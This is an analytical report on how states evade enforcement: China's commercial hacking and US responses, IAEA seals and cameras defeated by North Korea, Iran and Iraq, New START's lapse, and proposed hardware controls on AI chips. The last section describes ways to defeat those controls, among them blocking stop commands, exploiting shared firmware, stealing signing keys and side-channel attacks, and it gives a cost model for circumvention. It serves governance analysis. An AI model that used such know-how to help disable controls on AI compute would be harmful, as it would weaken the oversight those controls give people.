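In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal intellectual property and give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge was not legally binding. It also did not cover spying for military purposes, so a state laboratory that hacked a chip designer to unlock processors for the country's army would arguably not have broken it.

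Chinese hacking of companies did fall around this time. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, as FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) acknowledged. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* gives rough counts of operations against American targets: more than 60 in 2013, about two dozen around the time of the pledge, and a handful by 2016. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the two presidents made the pledge.

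American pressure may still have helped, because the 2014 indictment and the 2015 threat of sanctions also came before the pledge. But Xi was reorganising the army's hackers at the same time, and his anti-corruption campaign was stopping officers from using state resources for private business. FireEye thought all of these had contributed. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a more sceptical theory, that commercial spying may never have been a priority for the central government. If so, Xi pledged to stop something he already wanted to suppress.

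Some of the apparent fall may reflect better-hidden hacking, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Hackers may also have changed targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

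In 2016 China's foreign ministry said that it opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms" (Carrier Management, 2016). By early 2018 researchers reported that theft had increased again, and some thought that the Ministry of State Security had taken over the work from the army. In December 2018 the United States formally accused China of breaking the pledge. The pledge had lasted longer than the six-month effect of Sweden's file-sharing law, but it had no inspectors and no agreed penalty.

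### Tariffs and trade cases

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. In March 2018 the Trade Representative's office accused China of hacking American companies and pressing them to hand over technology. US tariffs began that July, 11 months after the investigation opened, and eventually covered about $370 billion of Chinese goods a year. China retaliated against most American exports.

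The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore almost all of the cost of the tariffs in 2018. The tariffs did lead to an agreement in January 2020, in which China promised stronger protection for trade secrets and an end to forced technology transfer. China later increased its criminal penalties for stealing trade secrets. But the Trade Representative's 2026 review found reform slow and complained about both trade secret protection and forced technology transfer, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). The office is hardly neutral, but its criticism is more credible because it had good reason to report that its own tariffs had worked.

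Goldsmith and Williams suggest that the result was weak partly because President Trump also wanted the tariffs to reduce the trade deficit and open Chinese markets, so China could not expect them to end if it only stopped stealing.

Governments seek narrower changes through cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2007 the United States complained that China prosecuted copyright pirates only above certain thresholds, such as 500 copies. A panel ruled in 2009 that the United States had not proved that the thresholds let commercial piracy go unpunished. The panel did rule against China for denying copyright to works its censors had not approved, and China changed that law in 2010.

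China also repealed disputed technology licensing rules in 2019, after the United States and the European Union had brought cases against them, though the tariffs may have been the bigger reason. In 2022 the EU challenged Chinese court orders that barred patent owners from suing in other countries and threatened daily fines if they did. Arbitrators largely sided with the EU in July 2025, nearly three and a half years later.

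These cases worked best against a written rule that China could amend without losing much. Covert hacking involves no such rule, and no government appears to have brought a WTO case over it. The United States has also weakened the WTO system it might use, by blocking the appointment of new appeals judges until the appeals body could no longer hear cases. It then appealed to that body after a panel found in 2020 that its Section 301 tariffs broke WTO rules.

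### Cutting off a company's supplies

Fujian Jinhua was a state-owned company building a $6 billion memory-chip factory in south-eastern China. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, and days later prosecutors charged it with stealing designs from Micron, an American competitor. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner suspended their joint work, and the project stalled within months.

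In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared spying charges US criminal trade secrets case*. When the Commerce Department listed the company earlier, it cited only "a significant risk" that Jinhua would become involved in activities contrary to American security interests, according to the state-run Global Times.

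Jinhua had therefore suffered most of the punishment more than five years before the verdict. Supply denial is useful against a state's companies because it works quickly. An agency can act on intelligence it could never show a jury, which also means it can ruin a company that did nothing wrong. The listing stopped only one factory, and another Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies, later became a substantial producer of the same kind of chip.

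Huawei was harder to cut off because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, made Huawei's best processors. In 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories depended on American machines, so it needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. It stopped supplying them that September, four months after the first version of the new rule.

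Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand, which the chip shortage had endangered. By 2024 its revenue was back to about 97% of the 2020 level, helped by processors made in China. The rule had set Huawei back roughly three years, and it could be evaded. In 2024 an analysis of a Huawei AI processor found a component that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer, Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

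### China's own leverage

The rule works only while the target needs American technology more than the United States needs anything from the target. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets. In July, after China agreed to approve licences faster, the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed less than two months earlier.

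That October China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to American semiconductor controls. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States in turn suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. In November 2026 China renewed its suspension for only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), while the April licensing system stayed in force.

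China can also refuse to buy. Its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the company said it expected to resume H20 sales to China. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from using the chip, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. The accusation was enough to damage sales, and China lost little by making it because the government already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

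On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) explains that exporting a model's core technology would require a licence if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the controls would affect Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 more than openly released models of similar size. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would therefore keep most of the income from its models while controlling who obtained the technology.

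China had already blocked one such transfer without the new list. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and Manus confirmed in August that it would remain independent.

### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government denies that it is the offender. In October 2026 the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and sanctioned five companies connected to Ding. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress competitors. The ministry attributed the success of Chinese AI to basic research and sustained investment.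 Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the ministry presents its own draft export controls as routine management aimed at no particular country.

The court record gives this account some support, since Jinhua won its case, prosecutors gave up their case against Pangang, and Ding's espionage convictions were thrown out. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of US hacking also made American complaints look hypocritical to many people outside China. But a government may have been involved even if prosecutors could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and Ding still went to prison for stealing Google's secrets. The ministry's argument about competition is stronger, because measures such as the chip controls hold back Chinese companies that nobody has accused of theft. China therefore has reason to doubt that better behaviour would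 end those measures.

### Why companies are easier to pressure than officials

| Instrument | Speed | Cost to the country using it | Proof required | How the target can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Years, and arrests are rare | Low, apart from exposing intelligence methods | Enough for a grand jury, then a criminal trial | Keep its agents at home |
| 2015 pledge | Intrusions fell over two years, mostly beforehand | Low | None | Hide the hacking or give it to another agency |
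| Section 301 tariffs | 11 months to the first tariffs | High, mostly for its own buyers | The government's own findings | Sell elsewhere and retaliate |
| WTO case | Two to three and a half years | Low | Enough to persuade independent judges | Amend the written rule |
| Supply denial | Weeks or months | Lost sales, and possible retaliation | An agency's assessment of risk | Develop other suppliers over several years |

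An indictment may have little effect on an intelligence officer who stays in China, where he draws a government salary, keeps his savings and may be promoted for the act that led to the indictment. A company usually needs foreign parts, banks or customers, and other countries can cut off its access to them without arresting anyone. This is why the denial order against ZTE was able to stop the company's main operations.

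Suppose a stolen chip design is worth $500 million to a government, and other countries might respond by cutting off a $6 billion factory, which would destroy half its value. A 20% chance of that response has an expected cost of $600 million, so the theft is no longer worthwhile. If the only likely response is a criminal charge against one officer, the theft is still worthwhile, because the government loses little more than that officer's freedom to travel abroad.

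Even an indictment can do more damage to a company than to its staff. Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, disbanded a month after American prosecutors unsealed charges against three of its employees in 2017. But the loss may have been small, because researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security, and its hackers could have continued the same work under another name.

A newer American law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, lets the government sanction foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The government could impose the October sanctions over Ding two months after he was acquitted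 of espionage because the law does not require proof that anyone meant to help a government.

ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that one of the five companies was MiraclePlus, which had invested in Ding's start-up. Three others were linked to MiraclePlus. The listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) shows that the sanctions freeze property within American reach and ban nearly all transactions with at least one of MiraclePlus's funds. Investors who would never face a criminal charge now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, though it is too early to know whether they are asking.

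Retaliation can also hurt the country that imposes it. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and others to a list of companies it links to China's military. China's finance ministry responded with a list of 46 American companies but exempted American-invested businesses established in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. Punishing those businesses would also have threatened Chinese jobs and investment.

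Pressure on companies is less effective when the state wants the theft or circumvention to happen. A government can subsidise a company that loses its suppliers, as local and national authorities in China have done for chip makers, or order it to take the risk anyway. A military laboratory that already has its chips and sells nothing abroad has little to lose if other countries catch it unlocking them, unlike a cloud company with customers in Europe.

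## What do treaties do about states that tamper with verification equipment?

Nuclear treaties are the main case in which governments have let outsiders install monitoring equipment in their facilities. The treaties set out how inspectors should report interference, but they rarely specify a punishment in advance. Sanctions over stolen technology can at least hurt a company that has foreign customers. But when a state disables a camera in its own nuclear plant, other governments have to agree to punish the state itself, and they often can't agree.

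North Korea cut the seals on its plutonium in 2002 and faced no binding UN sanctions until almost four years later. Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of air strikes throughout the 1990s. It gave up much more than North Korea did, although it obstructed inspectors for most of that time.

### Seals, cameras and accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that states do not move nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons programmes. These checks, called safeguards, start with bookkeeping. Each plant reports what it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements:

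material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 512 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the agency considers enough for a first bomb. But no measurement is exact, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth.

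Seals and cameras cover the time between measurements. For decades the IAEA's standard seal was a small metal cap closed over the ends of a wire. Technicians scratched the inside of each cap and photographed the scratches, then compared the cap with the photograph when an inspector brought it back. Newer seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any interruption. The cameras take pictures at set intervals from inside sealed housings and digitally sign each picture, so that an edited picture fails the signature check.

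Verification equipment spends months in a building that the inspected state owns and guards, and it can't keep out someone with the right tools. Designers therefore make it tamper-evident, so that interference leaves detectable traces even if nothing prevents it. A broken seal doesn't prove cheating, because workers sometimes damage seals by accident, but inspectors go back to measure whatever was behind it.

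The agency calls an unbroken chain of such evidence "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors can often restore it for a drum of uranium by weighing the drum and taking a sample, but they can't easily do so for a factory that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because the finished machines could be anywhere after a year without cameras.

### What states have promised

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, lists the main duties: the state must account for its nuclear material, supply design information for its facilities and give inspectors access to check both. After an incident such as an attack on a plant, it must also report on the material there "without delay".

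Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the test is whether inspectors can still do their work, and breaking a seal is not a separate offence with its own penalty. The agency's 35-member board can find that the agency is unable to verify that a state has not diverted material, without proof that any is missing. That is much easier to establish than what American prosecutors must prove in chip-smuggling cases.

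Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but this is difficult because at least nine of its fifteen members must agree and none of the five permanent members can use its veto.

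No step has a firm deadline. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report this to the Council until September 2026. In their joint statement *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States called the report a "mandatory action" that the board had postponed to give Iran more chances.

### North Korea cuts the seals

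North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors soon suspected that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and the oil shipments stopped. On December 12 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency proposed talks instead. On December 21 North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras, first at the reactor, then at the store that held about 8,000 spent fuel rods and at the plant for extracting plutonium from them. It ordered the inspectors out, and they left on December 31.

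On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice. North Korea claimed that one day was enough, because it had used up the rest of the notice period during an earlier threat to withdraw in 1993.

The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on February 12, less than eight weeks after the first seal was cut. The Council discussed the case in April but took no action. China preferred negotiations, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. In October 2003 North Korea said it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods. The rods probably held at least 25 kg of plutonium, enough for three bombs by the IAEA's measure.

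The UN Security Council imposed binding sanctions on North Korea on October 14, 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and almost 46 months after it cut the first seals. For years, the Council had failed to act on the tampering that made the test possible. A July 2006 resolution had told states to stop missile-related trade with North Korea, but it did not invoke the chapter of the UN Charter on which binding sanctions normally rest.

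Even those sanctions lost their official monitors in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked violations (Kenyon 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). The panel's final report had documented Russia's own violations.

### Iran removes the cameras

Iran has never left the NPT. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers it accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran then cut back its cooperation in stages.

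From February 2021, Iran let the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) extra cameras run but kept the recordings. That June, somebody sabotaged a workshop in Karaj, and when inspectors later examined the four cameras there, one camera's memory unit was missing. Iran blamed the attack, but the IAEA doubted that explanation. According to Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, IAEA director general Grossi warned the board that year that the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge was declining.

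In June 2022, as the IAEA's board prepared to criticise Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran told the agency that it was removing cameras. It took down 27, leaving about 40 that ordinary safeguards required. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to keep track of Iran's nuclear programme. Four years later, the IAEA still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

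Unlike the agreement with North Korea, the 2015 deal included a prepared penalty called snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto could not protect Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 28. They acted more than three years after the cameras came down, and in response to Iran's violations of the deal as a whole.

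Snapback formally restored the UN sanctions on Iran but could not make governments enforce them. Russia and China argue that the Security Council's role ended in October 2025. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council could not agree for a year on whom to appoint to the panel meant to monitor the sanctions, and that Russia and China then vetoed the panel's renewal.

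Snapback did not bring inspectors back either. Iran had agreed with Grossi on new inspection procedures on September 9, 2025. It announced that it would suspend them when the sanctions returned, and ended them that November after another board resolution criticizing Iran.

### Inspections in Iran in late 2026

By then, bombing had disrupted the inspections far more than the missing cameras had. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. IAEA (2025) reported that they returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn. Iran later stopped most of these visits, and a second American and Israeli campaign began in February 2026.

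In the autumn of 2026 inspectors visited only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The most worrying gap is in checks on 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month and that this stockpile could yield as many as ten bombs. By mid-November inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks.

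Some of the uranium may be buried under rubble. *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours more pressure on Iran, says Iran is not believed to have recovered it. But in February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and the IAEA could not go in to find out why.

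The agency knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. The Associated Press reports that Iran also worries about leaks, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's programme. These fears are reasonable for a country whose enemies might use an inspector's findings to choose targets. But they don't explain why Iran has also refused to send written reports, or why it hid activities from the agency long before anyone bombed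 it.

The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 on September 9, 2026, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). This time Russia and China opposed the referral. The Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because either country could veto new sanctions.

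### Iraq and the use of force

Iraq passed IAEA inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a nuclear bomb. It used undeclared material and buildings that inspectors did not visit, so it didn't need to break any seals.

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept an embargo in place until it did. A state can usually carry on until the Council agrees to punish it, as North Korea could, but in Iraq's case the Council had to agree before sanctions could end.

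Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents about the weapons programme. Iraq gave way after the Security Council backed the inspectors and the United States threatened force. Over the next year inspectors supervised the destruction of the main nuclear weapons sites.

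In November 1997 Richard Butler, who led the UN inspectors, reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of view of the monitoring cameras and appeared to have covered some lenses. A week later the Security Council banned travel by officials who obstructed inspections. Despite this support, the inspections ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. Iraq kept them out until November 2002.

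American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it. Inspections backed by an embargo and military threats had therefore worked better than most governments realised. But the embargo greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis, and Iraq's obstruction helped persuade outsiders that it still had something to hide. Iraq had complained that inspectors were spies, and American officials admitted in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence.

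Force can also destroy what inspectors need to see. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes the strikes on Iran as damaging verification as well as the nuclear programme. In 1991 Iraq could meet the demand that accompanied the threat of force by letting inspectors in, but Iran has less reason to believe that doing so would end the attacks.

### Satellites and New START

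American and Russian arms treaties rely partly on "national technical means", which are each country's own satellites, radars and other sensors. The inspected side never hosts this equipment. Since 1972, a series of treaties has barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors, for example by blinding a satellite, and from deliberately hiding weapons from them. A 1987 treaty also required crews at certain missile bases, on request, to open the roofs of their sheds within six hours and display the missiles for satellites to photograph.

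New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It kept the ban on interference and added up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Satellites can be used to count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so inspectors had to check those in person.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, although he promised to respect its limits. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension. The United States called the suspension invalid, and by June, in response, it had stopped sending Russia data on U.S. missiles and had cancelled Russian inspectors' visas.

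Neither side appears to have greatly exceeded the limits. The American government judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but could not be sure without inspections. Like the United States, Russia probably held back because the other side could add warheads in response.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for longer, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, quotes a Russian diplomat accusing the United States of preparing to return stored warheads to service, a claim that inspectors can no longer check.

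In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement for New START should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article from Russian state media (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Agreeing on that need is still far from agreeing on a new treaty. New START's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests still contains such a ban, but it protects only the means of checking on those tests.

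### Is tampering a useful warning?

One argument for tamper-evident equipment is that a state can't interfere with it without alerting everybody. A common reply is that the alert is worthless unless governments have already agreed how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé made a similar point in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, arguing that a violator worries less about being discovered than about what happens next.

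| State | What it did | How outsiders found out | Next collective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1997 | Moved equipment out of view and apparently covered lenses | UN monitors noticed | Travel ban after a week, on top of the embargo |
| North Korea, 2002 | Cut seals and disabled cameras | It announced its plans | UN sanctions after almost 46 months |
| Iran, 2022 | Removed 27 cameras | It told the IAEA | UN sanctions returned after more than 39 months |
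| Russia, 2022–2023 | Refused inspections | It told the United States | None |

Only Iraq tried to keep its interference quiet. Tamper-evident equipment is most useful in such cases, because a state that wants to look innocent must either leave the sealed material alone or risk exposure. It can still cheat somewhere the seals don't cover, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Evidence of covert tampering can also be ambiguous. Iran might have removed the memory unit that went missing at Karaj, or it might have been lost in the sabotage, either by accident or as part of the saboteurs' plan.

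The other three governments refused openly, so the problem was clear without physical evidence such as a scratched metal cap. A state that refuses openly gives up its claim to be cooperating, but it can present the refusal as a political dispute and blame the other side, as all three did. Inspectors know exactly when their information stopped, but very little about what happened afterwards.

A warning can prevent a weapon only if governments decide on a response and it takes effect before the state finishes the work. North Korea said it needed about ten months to extract its plutonium. The IAEA warned the Security Council almost immediately, but the Council took nearly five times those ten months to respond. Iran's uranium leaves much less time, because a state with working centrifuges could enrich it from 60% to weapons grade within weeks.

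Treaties can still have some effect on states that violate them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defences forbade it. The treaty set no penalty, but the United States eventually refused to sign further agreements on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The United States had found the radar years before it could have mattered, and could withhold agreements that the Soviet Union wanted.

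An agreed response is not enough by itself either. Snapback avoided the kind of veto that had protected North Korea, yet a year later inspectors had less access to Iran than before. The main cause was the war, but Iran also had little reason to think that readmitting inspectors would get the sanctions lifted again. Iraq at least had a written promise that the embargo would end when it disarmed, but that promise became much less credible once American officials suggested that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power.

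## What can law add to controls on AI chips when the likely circumventor is a state?

Law can do a lot to stop a cloud company from breaking a control on its AI chips. It can do much less against a government that already holds the chips, unless that government has agreed to inspections or still needs something from its suppliers. The strongest proposed controls exist only as designs, so any assessment has to rely on what their designers expect and on the record of other technical measures.

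### Licences, limits and sealed boxes

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would only show where a chip is. Other proposals would let somebody stop it from working.

An operating licence is a digital file that a chip needs to run at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each licence allows a fixed amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the licence. Each licence also names one chip and has a higher number than the last, so the owner can't copy it to another chip or use it twice.

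The same meter could enforce a permanent usage limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of 20 such controls, describes proposals to halt a chip after a set number of operations and another proposal to limit an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

A licence works as an off-switch because it expires, and an owner who blocks messages to the chip cannot receive a renewal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that owners control which messages reach their chips, so they could block a command to stop.

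A more ambitious proposal, flexHEG, would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor, which could monitor everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, and block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. If somebody opened the enclosure, sensors would cause the secret keys to be deleted. The designers could also make the chip destroy itself by blowing microscopic fuses.

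### What the designers assume about attackers

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who will spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who will spend heavily but in secret, and those who will spend heavily and don't care who knows. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how well existing chip security would protect a licensing system from an owner who tampers with it.

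*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) assumes that a state under treaty verification would cheat secretly, since a state willing to cheat openly could just stop cooperating. A tamper-evident enclosure would then be enough. A promise about future use needs more protection, because the state might openly break it and assign thousands of experts to defeating the controls. The chip would then have to destroy itself before anyone could disable the guarantee processor.

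Petrie and Aarne concede that governments can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that the cost per chip is hard to estimate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives one reason better enclosures are difficult to build. AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast connections to other chips, and both have to pass through the enclosure.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist highly motivated states, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured flexHEG's central design or tested it against physical attacks.

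### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can do. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in the way a chip checks its licence. Well-resourced groups in permissive countries could also disturb a chip's power supply or deduce its secrets from the power it uses. Governments could edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory, or plant a backdoor during design or manufacturing.

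He argues that controls don't have to be unbreakable. For companies and non-state groups, breaking a control should cost more than obeying it. When a government attacks, the attack should leave evidence that others can detect.

The standard for companies and groups works if obeying is cheap. A cloud company that only has to file reports has little reason to spend millions to avoid them. But a buyer who can't lawfully get a licence has to choose between breaking the control and owning a nearly useless chip. Breaking the control is then worthwhile if it costs less than a working chip is worth.

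Ansari also argues that physical attacks by governments don't scale, because even a very capable state could not economically edit thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne warn, however, that a state could exploit one flaw in the control's logic across all its chips, and might develop a systematic process for disabling the hardware.

Whether a single break would unlock every chip depends on the design. It would if the attacker found a flaw in shared firmware, stole the key that signs licences, or obtained a secret common to all the chips. Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a secret. But if each chip had its own key inside its own enclosure, opening one enclosure would not unlock the other chips. An update might repair a flaw in firmware, but a government that had taken control of its chips would not have to install it.

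The standard for governments has a different weakness. A damaged enclosure is evidence only if someone outside the government can examine it, and a software attack may not damage the enclosure.

### The sums for an individual, a company and a government

The earlier inequality gives a rough test of these claims: someone circumvents if the benefit, *B*, exceeds the technical cost, *c*, plus the chance of punishment, *p*, times the loss that punishment would cause, *F*.

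Suppose, using invented figures, that an unlocked chip is worth $20,000 more to its owner than a locked one. An individual has one chip, a cloud company has 5,000 and a government has 100,000. The company spends $20 million finding a method and $1,000 applying it to each chip. The government spends $200 million on research, then either $10 per chip if one flaw unlocks them all or $25,000 per chip if technicians must open each enclosure.

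| Who decides | *B* | *c* | *p* | *F* | *c* + *pF* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with a ready-made tool | $20,000 | $200 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $250 | Circumvents |
| Cloud company | $100 million | $25 million | 30% | $400 million | $145 million | Obeys |
| Government, imposed control, one flaw for all chips | $2 billion | $201 million | 20% | $1 billion | $401 million | Circumvents |
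| Government, imposed control, each chip opened separately | $2 billion | $2.7 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $2.9 billion | Obeys |
| Government, agreed control, one flaw for all chips | $2 billion | $201 million | 60% | $5 billion | $3.2 billion | Obeys |

For individuals, as for modchip buyers, the law works mainly by shutting down sellers of circumvention tools, which raises *c*.

The law has the most influence over the company. Auditors and whistleblowers can raise *p*, while fines, prison for managers and the loss of future supplies can raise *F*. The company obeys as long as its chance of punishment stays above about 19%.

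With an imposed control, the chip's design determines whether circumvention is worthwhile for the government. If every enclosure needs separate work, the technical cost alone exceeds the benefit. If one flaw unlocks all the chips, the threatened punishment adds only $200 million to a cost that is far too low to deter the government. A foreign legislature can do little to deter this government with threats, but it can influence *c* by regulating the manufacturer before the chips leave the factory.

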